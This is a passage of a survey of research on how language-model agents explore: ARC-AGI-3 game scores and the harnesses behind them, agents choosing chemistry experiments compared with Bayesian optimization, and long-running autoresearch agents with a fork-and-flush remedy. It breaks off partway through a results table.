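Before the full release, the foundation held a contest on six preview games in the summer of 2025. It ranked entries by the number of levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, so an agent could afford to waste many. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe an entry that contained no language model. It worked as follows:

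1. The program divides the picture into patches of a single colour and masks the status bar, because a ticking counter would make every picture look new.
2. It ranks the patches by how much they look like something to click on.
3. It stores every distinct picture as a point on a map and records where each action led.
4. It tries an untested, highly ranked action in the current picture. If there is none, it takes the shortest known route to a picture that has one. When none remain anywhere, it moves on to lower-ranked actions.

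The graph search program has no information about the goal and does not infer the rules. Yet with 4,000 actions per game, it solved 10 levels of the three hidden preview games. The best language model entry, which used GPT-4.1 to write Python code, solved 5, and random play solved 6. GPT-4.1's score comes from a single run, so the one-level difference from random play means little, but the five-level gap to the graph search is large.

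The graph search won by being thorough rather than efficient. In its full eight-hour runs, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, but it needed about 69,000 actions to solve level 6 of the game vc33, compared with about 50 for humans, according to the foundation. If that level stayed the same between the preview and the release, 69,000 actions would score about 0.00005 percent on it under the new formula, though the foundation would have stopped the search after 250. The method also works only in games where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and even then some levels have too many possible situations to map.

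### From half a percent to a hundred

At launch, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that the record at the end of June was still only 1.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8 percent, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.2 percent.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with the provider adapter, a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

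Other developers soon reached similar scores, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50 |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9 |
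| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 97.46 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not listed | 97.72 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not listed | 99.09 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100.00 |

The harness in the last entry comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other three models' October and November scores may also depend on an adapter.

Smaller models released in the same months did worse. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 percent on the first and 2.82 percent on the second. Unless the harness held these models back, a model can be good at inferring a rule from given examples and still be bad at finding one by acting.

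### Two settings

Part of the increase came from letting models keep more of their earlier reasoning and messages. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

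OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and switching from deletion to compaction, which replaces the full conversation with a summary when it grows too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. Sol now solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

Because the formula squares the ratio of actions, the tripled score may overstate the change in behaviour. Sol could have tripled its score on the same levels by using about 40 percent fewer actions. Completing more levels also raises the score, and the six-level example suggests that Sol both completed more levels and used fewer actions.

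Forgetting does not explain the whole gap with people, however. From the foundation's logs, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent, still ahead of Sol with both settings on. (That average is far below 100 because people who gave up on a level got nothing for it, while the baseline comes only from those who finished.)

Astra's results show how the harness interacts with reasoning. The table gives Astra's score on the semi-private games and the total cost of each run, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

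| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning per move raised the score and lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. This is probably because the standard harness makes the model reconstruct the game from its notes at every move, so its play depends on how well it reasons at that moment, while the adapter lets it build on its earlier conclusions. ARC Prize scores only one run per setting, so the differences among the adapter results may well be noise.

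An agent that takes few actions can still be expensive. The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers at most about $21 per game.

### Rules in shorthand and rules in code

The standard harness kept only what Astra wrote down, so the quality of its notes mattered. ARC Prize observed that Astra recorded a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. These notes served a similar purpose to Park and colleagues' map record, but they stored rules instead of places, and Astra had to decide what to record. ARC Prize did not test Astra without the shorthand, so nobody knows how much of the score depends on it.

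Some developers build this habit into the harness and make the model write the rules as a program. Several of the highest scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* come from such systems. The basic cycle has five steps:

1. The agent makes a few moves and logs every picture.
2. It writes a program that takes a picture and an action and predicts the next picture.
3. It runs the program on the log. Wherever the prediction differs from what happened, the program is wrong and the agent revises it.
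4. When the program reproduces the whole log, the agent searches inside it for a series of moves that wins.
5. It plays those moves in the real game. If the game departs from the prediction, the agent adds the new evidence to the log and goes back to step 2.

The agent saves moves in step 4, because simulating a move doesn't require making it in the game. If a level has four possible moves and the solution takes 12, there are almost 17 million sequences of that length. A program can search through them in simulation, but nobody could try them all in the game.

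Three entries from July used variations of the cycle. In Retrodict, a theory must reproduce the recorded history before the agent may use any real moves on it, and its developer reported 99.9 percent on the public games. The developer of baseline1, which plans with a tested Python program, reported 99.0 percent at a cost of $400, seven weeks before Astra's result. OPINE-World, which uses one agent to play and another to rewrite the program and try to break it, scored 78.4 percent.

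An agent that checks its program against old evidence still has to explore, because more than one program can fit that evidence. Suppose a key has moved a block to the right every time the agent pressed it, and the block has always stood on blue floor. A program that moves the block on any floor and one that moves it only on blue both reproduce the log perfectly. To choose between them, the agent has to press the key with the block on another colour, which is the kind of trial that Gemini 3 Pro failed to make with the lights. Writing both programs down makes this trial easier to find, because the agent can search for a situation in which their predictions differ, but some part of the agent still has to do that search.

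The goal is harder to check than the mechanics. Until the agent first completes a level, the log contains no example of winning, so any guess about the goal that has not yet failed remains possible. The easy first level helps because it gives the agent one example before the difficult levels.

Agents can also score highly without writing a full program. NVIDIA had its agent, AVO, interact with the games directly because it wanted to test a general-purpose agent without a layer designed for them. Strands Agents, a software toolkit whose developers use its ARC-AGI-3 score to promote it, keeps the history in an external log, and the agent retrieves what it needs from there. The developers cite research in which this approach used between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens of specialised harnesses such as Schema, with similar scores. The Strands agent still wrote 734 small scripts over 25 games,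 so the distinction between direct interaction and writing programs is not sharp.

Astra could not run code. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize gives models no tools unless it states otherwise. A strong enough model can apparently keep its theory of a game in words or shorthand and work out the consequences itself. For a weaker model, a program catches errors in the theory and does the planning.

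### Whose score is it?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the software around Astra deserves the credit. The same model scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning and the standard harness. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent to clearing every level when it used an Nvidia harness. Those two results may come from different sets of games, because outsiders normally work with the public ones.

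The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that gains from special harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. Its example supports the weaker conclusion that they carry over to some unfamiliar games but not others, because the first game was apparently also new to the harness's builders.

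OpenAI replies that the standard harness is not neutral. The company says its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning and its products preserve that reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures the models in a condition few users encounter. Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings fair if the developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all customers. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers make comparisons less equal, but finds this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

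Both sides are partly right, as a comparison of two OpenAI models shows.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra, the newer model, scored 55 points higher than Sol on the same harness. Switching to the better harness added 25 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, which attributes the gains from both the new model and the better harness to the model alone.

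The adapter only returns the model's own conclusions to it, so the model still has to choose every trial and interpret the result. It doesn't do arithmetic for the model, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues' summary did for GPT-4, or supply a designer's ideas about how to play, as a harness with built-in strategies does. The higher score is therefore the better guide to how well Astra explores, because a low score with the standard harness can come from poor trials or from losing what good trials revealed. But Astra got the higher score with a working memory, and a developer who deploys it without one should expect something closer to the lower score.

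### Practice on similar games

A high score could also come from practice, because a developer could generate thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them. The foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoned about a puzzle made of numbers and named the right colour for each. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code, so both must have been in the model's training data.

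The foundation's main defence is to keep the test games hidden and make them differ from the public ones. It also asks providers not to retain data and compares scores on the two sets, since familiarity with the public games should raise scores on those games first. The comparison is hard to interpret because the April paper describes the public games as the easier set, while the foundation's current testing policy calls them the harder one. Sol's higher score on the public games is expected if they are easier, but could be a sign of familiarity if they are harder. The comparison can show little about the newest models anyway, because their scores on the hidden games are close to 100 percent.

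The contest results make it unlikely that leaked games explain high scores in general. Entries run offline on games that the foundation does not send to commercial providers, and Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent. At an earlier stage, its entry used Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, and played by writing Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools lowered its score and better base models raised it. But Tufa built its system for these games, so the result does not rule out that practice helped.

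The best reply to the worry is that practice is a legitimate way to learn to explore. Jiang and colleagues, for example, trained a model to gather information in one attempt for use in the next. It matters more whether the skill carries over to other settings. ARC-AGI-3 cannot test this, because all its games share the same grid, the same few controls and fully predictable rules. ARC Prize calls the format tightly bounded and does not claim that Astra's result shows human-level general intelligence. An agent that masters these games may still explore badly where outcomes are noisy, where the options are not on the screen or where an action cannot be undone.

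### Sampling and curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that current language model agents explore only at random, not out of curiosity. A model's weights stay fixed while it acts, so it always applies the same function to whatever text it receives. Raising the temperature, making repeated attempts or searching through many lines of reasoning changes how the harness samples from that function but does not improve the agent's knowledge of its surroundings.

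They take their definition of curiosity from reinforcement learning. A curious agent has to

- predict how its environment will respond to its actions,
- improve those predictions from what it observes during the task,
- choose actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve,
- keep the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the text it can read at once.

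For open-ended work, they add that the agent must also decide for itself what to investigate.

The definition refers to improvement because an agent that only seeks surprises can get stuck. In a well-known thought experiment, such an agent finds a television showing random noise and watches it forever, since it can never predict the next picture. An agent that seeks better predictions would stop watching, because its predictions would not improve. However, in WorldLLM, a system that Amayuelas and colleagues present as meeting all four conditions, seeking out wrong predictions worked better than seeking improvement, which was hard to estimate.

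The strongest counterargument is that a fixed function can learn if its input includes the history. UCB1, for example, uses a fixed formula in which only the counts and averages change, yet it directs trials toward the arms it has tried least. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this for the first two conditions, but reply that learning from the prompt does not by itself make an agent choose informative actions, and that the agent loses what it has learned when the text drops out of the context window.

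The second part of that reply is now weaker, because compaction and Astra's notes both preserve conclusions after the original observations are gone. A harness that stores the rules as a program meets the memory condition even more clearly, and it also meets the first two conditions.

Experiments are needed to test whether an agent chooses actions for the information they provide. Amayuelas and colleagues propose offering the agent several actions that are about equally useful for the task, seeing whether it prefers the most informative one, and checking that the preference disappears when the signal behind it is removed. Park and colleagues' grid came close to the first half of this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to prefer the more informative actions there and Claude Opus 4.6 did not, so the answer may differ between models.

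Zhang and colleagues' results are also evidence against calling all such exploration random. More reasoning generally led models to favour the less familiar of two arms, although they showed almost no such preference in a harder task. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves concede that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, we can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the agents lack it.

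Astra's low action counts do not show whether it acts to learn the rules or only to win. In most of these games, the moves that make progress also reveal the rules, so an agent that only tries to win will still learn a great deal. A game that distinguishes the two motives would need a detour that brings the player no closer to the goal but lets it learn something it will need several levels later.

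## Choosing which laboratory experiment to run next

An agent that chooses laboratory experiments poorly wastes chemicals, equipment time and money. Chemists already have statistical software for choosing the next experiment. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with this software on seven sets of published results. These covered two chemical reactions, two proteins, self-assembling peptides, metal catalysts and molecules for solar cells. The language models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7.

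In one task, the agent chose a base, a solvent, a temperature, a concentration and a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst and changes how it works). It had ten rounds of five experiments to find a high-yield combination among 1,728. The seven tasks had between 301 and 159,129 candidates and allowed between 30 and 100 experiments. A program simulated each experiment by looking up its result in a table.

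### Predictions with error bars

The statistical competitor is Bayesian optimization, which works in a loop:

1. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested candidate $x$, this model gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$.
2. A rule known as the acquisition function turns the two numbers into a score.
3. The laboratory tests the candidates with the highest scores, adds the results to the data and starts again.

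The statistical model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates give similar results. Its predictions are therefore fairly certain for candidates similar to those already tested and uncertain for very different ones.

One acquisition function is UCB, which here scores a candidate as $\mu + 2\sigma$. Another is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best result so far, $f^{\star}$, counting any shortfall as zero:

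$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu - f^{\star})\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma\,\phi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu - f^{\star}}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve.

Suppose the best yield so far is 80 percent. Candidate A has a predicted yield of 78 percent with an uncertainty of 2 points, and candidate B has a predicted yield of 60 percent with an uncertainty of 15. A greedy rule picks A. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks B, by 90 to 82, and so does expected improvement, by 0.64 to 0.17. B will probably yield less than A, but it has a better chance of a yield well above 80 percent.

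### Three prompts and three set-ups

Akke and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt to separate what a model knows about chemistry from how it searches.

- The default version gives the real names of the ingredients and some of their properties.
- The alias version keeps the properties but replaces the names with labels such as "ligand4". (For proteins it hides only which protein it is, because models recognize amino acids from almost any description.)
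- The blind version removes the chemistry. Ligands become vehicles, solvents become animals, and the task is to find the best combination.

In an eighth data set, on a group of crystals, every model proposed one of the best three of 192 candidates in its first batch when the prompt named the ingredients. This stopped when aliases replaced the names. The models had probably memorized the answer, so the researchers left that data set out of the main results.

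They also varied whether the model answered without reasoning, answered with reasoning, or worked as an agent with a tool. The tool ran the same statistical model that the language models were compared with and returned the highest-scoring candidates, but the agent still decided which experiments to run.

### About three quarters of the way

For each run, Akke and colleagues tracked the best result so far and the share of the top 2 percent of candidates that the agent had found. They took the area $A$ under each curve, which rewards early success, and rescaled it:

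$$\text{score} = \frac{A - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best statistical}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

Scores are scaled so that random choice gets 0 and the best statistical method gets 1. In a comparison with ten runs per condition, the reasoning models' scores had 95 percent intervals of 0.66 to 0.82 with real names and 0.63 to 0.77 with the blind prompt.

A score of 1 is hard to reach because the researchers picked the best statistical method for each data set after seeing the results, and a laboratory would not know in advance which method that was. But no set-up clearly beat the average of the statistical methods either. With real names, however, the language models beat the best method on two data sets, the solar-cell molecules and the peptides. Adding the tool did not reliably raise the score.

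Chemical knowledge gave an advantage of about one batch of experiments over the blind prompt. The benefit is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval runs from slightly below zero to 2.6 batches. It is also smaller than one might expect, given that the language models could use what they knew to choose their first batch, while the statistical methods had to choose theirs at random.

### The famous ligand

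In one of the reactions, knowledge of chemistry hurt performance. The best ligand, CgMe-PPh, had only 13 hits on Google Scholar, while X-Phos, a popular choice for this class of reactions, had 2,600. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose each.

| Prompt | CgMe-PPh (best) | X-Phos |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Blind | 48.5% | 12.3% |

Random choice among the twelve ligands would pick the best one 8.3 percent of the time, so GPT-5.4 did worse than chance when it could read the names. In a fifth of its runs, it never mentioned CgMe-PPh. In other runs, it sometimes called the ligand a valuable target for exploration and then left it out. Qwen3.5 showed a similar bias, but the other three models did not. The same problem occurred with the tank top in the clothing bandit, but here the prior knowledge came from real chemistry.

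On the catalyst data set, the models had a different bias. They tended to start with mixtures of only two metals, as a careful chemist might, but most of the best catalysts contained four.

### Close to what is already on the list

Scores cannot show how an agent searches, so Akke and colleagues also analyzed the choices themselves. They fitted a formula to them, much as Zhang and colleagues did for bandits:

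$$P(x) \;\propto\; \exp\{V\mu(x) + U\sigma(x)\}.$$

Here $V$ measures how strongly an agent favours candidates with a high predicted result, and $U$ measures how strongly it favours uncertain ones. The same Gaussian process supplied $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every agent, so the numbers are comparable across agents.

With the blind prompt, the reasoning models had a $U$ of about −2.8. If two candidates had the same predicted result but one was more uncertain by one standard deviation, the models were about 16 times less likely to choose the more uncertain one. They avoided uncertainty more than any of the statistical methods that make predictions, including the greedy method.

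The second measure, novelty, is the share of a candidate's parts that differ from the most similar earlier experiment, compared with a random choice. The reasoning models stayed closer to their earlier experiments than every statistical method except one that changes one part of the best candidate so far, and reasoning made them stay even closer. The researchers call this clustering "context-stickiness".

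### Plans to explore

By contrast, when a second language model, GPT-5-mini, read the models' written reasoning, it found some idea about exploring in 92 percent of the traces. In 94 percent of those cases, the next batch included at least one of the ingredients or settings that the idea named.

GPT-5-mini then rated, from 0 to 1, how much the agent aimed to explore in each trace. For the reasoning models, this rating had no detectable correlation with the novelty of the chosen experiments and correlated only weakly with the number of new ingredients or settings they included. For agents with the tool, the correlations were positive.

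A model can carry out its plan and still explore very little, because each experiment combines several conditions and the model may vary only a few of them. In one case, the tool had identified an untested ligand in a particular solvent as highly uncertain. The Qwen3.5 agent already had two experiments with that ligand, so it filled the last two places in its batch of five with X-Phos, a ligand that had done well before, and changed the temperature in one and the base in the other. It described the batch as balanced, but all five experiments used the same concentration and four used the same base.

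This failure differs from the knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2, which worked out the right button and then pressed another. Here the models did roughly what they said they would, but learned little from it. Telling them to consider every candidate and to reduce uncertainty did not change how novel their choices were, although the researchers tried only one such instruction.

### Removing the history

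If the models cluster around the experiments listed in the prompt, removing the list should help. Akke and colleagues removed it for the agents, which could still learn from past results through the tool. They also switched off the tool's filters, because agents that could not see their earlier choices kept applying the same filters. A separate test with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 showed that removing the list caused most of the change.

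The table gives approximate novelty, where 0 is a random choice. For a candidate with four parts, −0.25 means one more part than usual matches the nearest earlier experiment. The agent rows cover only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.

| Who chooses | Real names | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Greedy statistical method | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Reasoning models | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| Agents with the tool | −0.30 | −0.26 |
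| Agents with the tool, no history | −0.25 | −0.22 |

By this measure, removing the history brought the agents only to about the level of the greedy method, or slightly above it. The change in $U$ was larger. With the blind prompt, the agents had been about six times as likely to choose the less uncertain of two otherwise equal candidates as the more uncertain one. Without the history, this ratio fell to about two and a half, which is in the range of Thompson sampling. The agents' stated plans also matched their choices more closely.

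The researchers conclude that the history causes the clustering. The experiment supports this, but it does not show that the models can explore well by themselves. An agent that cannot see past results has to rely on the tool, and it can explore by requesting UCB's suggestions. The improvement may therefore come largely from the statistical method.

The extra exploration also did not measurably improve the scores. With budgets this small, staying close to a good result can be sensible, and Akke and colleagues had too few data sets to establish when it is. Their claim that poor exploration is the main limit on performance therefore goes further than their evidence.

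*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a related effect in small models that call software tools. Keeping a failed call and its error message in the transcript made all six models more likely to repeat the call exactly. Most of the effect came from the call itself, whatever the message said. If larger models behave similarly, clearing a research agent's chat history could remove a source of bias as well as useful information.

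### Beliefs that move too far

Akke and colleagues also tested how the models responded to new results. A rational agent cannot predict the direction in which its next result will change its belief. If it expected to become more confident in a ligand, it should already be more confident. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If $b_t$ is the agent's belief at step $t$ that a ligand is the best, then

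$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{t+1} - b_t \mid \text{everything known at } t\,] = 0.$$

If an agent's high beliefs tend to rise further and its low ones to fall further, it is sticking too closely to its earlier view. If they tend to move back toward the middle instead, it overreacted to earlier results.

A second test compares how much an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. If the agent gives each option $v$ a probability $\pi_v$ of being the best, its uncertainty is $1 - \sum_v \pi_v^2$, and movement is the sum of the squared changes in these probabilities. For a rational agent, the two amounts are equal on average. Suppose an agent gives each of two ligands a 50 percent chance of being the best and then moves to 70 and 30. Uncertainty falls from 0.50 to 0.42, and movement is also 0.08. If the agent first jumps to 90 and 10 and then returns to 70 and 30, uncertainty still falls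 by 0.08, but movement is 0.40.

GPT-5-mini estimated the beliefs from the written reasoning. Errors in these estimates look like overreaction, because an estimate that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and checked the correction on a simulated rational agent.

Even with the correction, the models overreacted with every prompt. The first batch of results changed their beliefs roughly three times as much as later batches did. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices showed the same pattern, but that check is weaker than it looks because an agent may test one ligand now and another later without changing its mind about either.

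### Stubborn, indifferent or too easily swayed

Earlier studies came to the opposite conclusion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found that models cling to their first opinion when they forecast events, discuss contested questions or judge scientific papers. Measurement errors cannot easily explain this, since they push the score towards overreaction. The results probably differ because *Martingale Score* compared the beginning of a model's answer with its end, while the laboratory models received new measurements in every round. Perhaps both groups of models relied too much on the text in front of them, which was their own first opinion in one case and a list of results in the other. Neither study tests this directly.

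*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) found that models ignored experimental results. The agents had five rounds of 128 experiments to find genes that affect a given trait of a cell. In some runs, the researchers replaced the true results with random ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 such genes with true results and 54 with random ones.

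Akke and colleagues suggest that the prompt still listed the same genes when the results were false, so a model whose choices cluster around the listed genes would choose much as before. This explanation fits poorly with their finding of overreaction, because a model that overreacts to results should do worse when they are false.

Newer models and a better understanding of the task explain more. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in *Biology-in-the-loop*, with ten rounds of 100 genes. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many relevant genes as random choice when the prompt included earlier results, and 4.38 times as many when it didn't. The model used the results, but most of its success came from what it already knew about the genes. An agent also learns little about one gene from another gene's result unless it knows how the two are related. In the reaction with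 1,728 combinations, by contrast, every ligand appears in 144 of them, so the agent can learn something about many combinations from each result.

This also helps explain why language models did better against Bayesian methods in the gene search. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.81, while BioBO, a Bayesian method that starts afresh with each search, scored 2.59. With many thousands of genes and only 1,000 tests, good initial guesses matter a great deal. But Gemini's progress slowed in later rounds, and within each search it covered a narrower range of biology than BioBO.

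*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on five sets of reactions, with 20 experiments per run. The models also explored more broadly, which conflicts with Akke and colleagues' results. MacKnight and colleagues measured breadth by how evenly a run used the available ingredients. An agent can score well on this measure by trying many ingredients but changing only one at a time, which Akke and colleagues count as low novelty. But Akke's models also tried few new ingredients, so the different measures cannot fully explain the disagreement. MacKnight and colleagues still recommend Bayesian optimization for unfamiliar chemistry.

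### A robot that mixes dyes

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a real robot to mix three food dyes with water to match how a target mixture absorbed light. Claude Opus 5 could run Python and saw its full history, but the prompt did not mention dyes. Each method had 48 experiments per target.

| Target | Claude Opus 5 | Bayesian optimization |
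|---|---|---|
| 1 | matched after 10 | matched after 21 |
| 2 | matched after 23 | matched after 34 |
| 3 | matched after 11 | not matched |

Claude began with equal amounts of all four liquids, then tried each liquid alone and fitted curves to the results. Bayesian optimization used random mixtures for its first 12 experiments, which explains part of its delay. The problem also suits an agent that stays close to earlier results, because small changes in the mixture cause small changes in colour. The comparison had only one run per target and method, so it shows that such an agent can succeed in a real laboratory but gives little evidence of how often.

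Claude used its experiments less efficiently after it had succeeded. On the first target, it got its best result in experiment 20, then used much of the remaining budget on nearly identical mixtures, trying to get a slightly better score from measurement noise. At 4.5 minutes each, the last 28 experiments took about two hours. This was partly because the run had a fixed length and Claude could not stop early.

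### What a laboratory would lose

Running the language model costs little by comparison. Qin and colleagues paid $20.83 for 144 of Claude's choices, or about 14 cents per experiment. The larger loss comes from experiments that yield little information. If GPT-5.4 chose 50 real experiments the way it chose in the ligand task, about 32 would use X-Phos and about three would use the best ligand.

A real laboratory might never notice that its agent had explored too little, because it would see only a good yield and a log full of plans to explore. Akke and colleagues knew the best combination only because somebody had already tested them all. A laboratory would learn more about the agent's exploration by calculating how far each proposed batch is from the earlier experiments, which takes a few lines of code.

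Lookup tables also leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. In a table, no experiment fails because of a blocked pipette, every experiment costs the same, and the agent cannot notice anything that was not recorded. The seven tasks cover only short searches through fixed lists of options. Stronger models have since succeeded GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, so the size of these faults may have changed.

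Several groups have concluded that laboratories should combine the two methods. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes language models and Bayesian optimization as complementary. It cites a study of chemical reactions in which an agent that left the calculations to a Bayesian program beat either method alone. Akke's agents had a similar tool but gained little from it, perhaps because they could overrule it. Edwards and colleagues removed that option by having their language model pick the genes for the first three rounds and a program trained on 1,349 earlier gene searches pick the rest. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this combination scored 5.67, compared with 4.81 for Sol alone and 4.83 for the program alone.

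## Agents that run research for days

Unlike the chemistry agents, which chose each experiment from a fixed list, an agent that writes software or designs a neural network can try any program it can write. Developers now leave agents to work alone for days in a loop often called autoresearch, in which the agent writes a candidate solution, runs it, gets a score and decides what to change next. One run can test hundreds of candidates, but the agent may use them all to refine its first idea instead of exploring others.

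*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents use that time. The Microsoft Research team includes Akshay Krishnamurthy, first author of the 2024 study of GPT-4 and the five buttons. They ran GitHub's coding agent, mostly with a GPT-5.6 model, on 13 tasks that included packing shapes into a small rectangle, scheduling jobs on machines and tracing groundwater pollution to its source. A program scored every submission. Each run had a budget of $60 to $1,000 for model calls, and a typical run took 5 to 107 hours, depending on the task.

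### Eight runs of the same agent

On a task from a programming contest run by the Japanese site AtCoder, eight runs with the same model, instructions and starting files had best scores ranging from 68.3 to 100.0. The runs stalled for long stretches at different scores, and the gaps remained wide after much more computing. On another contest problem, AHC014, the best run scored 59.8 and the worst 7.8.

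This makes the agent unreliable in a way that a single run can't reveal. An agent stuck at 68 and an agent stuck at 100 both find that their latest changes no longer help. The agent stuck at 68 is much like one with a suffix failure on the five buttons, except that here nobody knows the best option.

Two agents could choose the same approach and score differently because one programmed it better, so different scores do not prove that the runs explored too little. Cai and colleagues therefore compared the solutions themselves.

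### A map of the solutions

They built a map for each of five tasks:

1. They took up to 51 evenly spaced submissions from each run.
2. A language model rewrote each program as a description of what it does, so that shared formatting would not make two programs look alike.
3. The same model read three descriptions at a time and ranked the three possible pairs by how similar their strategies were.
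4. A fitting procedure used about 6,000 of these rankings to place the submissions on a flat map, with similar ones close together.

On the first contest problem, the eight runs settled into five clusters, which Cai and colleagues call idea basins, and later submissions mostly stayed near earlier ones from the same run. On AHC014, the two best runs shared one cluster and the other six shared another. If the clusters were unrelated to quality, the two runs in the smaller cluster would be the top two only one time in 28.

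The map represents the language model's judgments well. It correctly predicted 85 percent of the rankings the researchers had held back, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 56 percent for predictions based only on which run each submission came from. A second fitting method predicted 83 percent and produced similar clusters with less distinct edges. But these figures measure agreement with the model, and a skilled programmer might group the solutions differently.

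The clusters also need some caution, because the clustering method divides any set of points into groups, whether or not there are real gaps between them. On the job-scheduling task, the clusters overlapped and runs moved freely between them, so Cai and colleagues draw no conclusions from that map. Some closeness is also inevitable, because an agent that edits its last program will usually produce a similar one. The maps are good evidence that runs on several tasks stayed near their early ideas, but weaker evidence that this caused the low scores.

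### Copying the files and clearing the chat

The remedy takes advantage of the differences between runs. If $B$ is the total budget, it works as follows:

1. Start four agents with empty folders and let each spend about $0.06B$.
2. Keep the agent with the highest score and stop the others. The remaining agent, the leader, continues alone until total spending reaches $0.33B$.
3. Give copies of the leader's files to four new agents with empty chat histories, and let each spend about $0.06B$.
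4. Make the best of the four the new leader and let it continue alone.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 when spending reaches $0.66B$, and let the last leader use up the budget.

Cai and colleagues call the copying "forking" and the clearing "flushing". The new agents can read everything the leader built but not the conversation in which it decided what to build.

The three rounds of four agents use about 72 percent of the budget, and three quarters of that goes to agents that the harness then stops. The final solution therefore builds on work from only about 46 percent of the budget. The method still clearly beat a single run that discarded no work.

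| Method, at equal cost | Average score | Average standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.26 |
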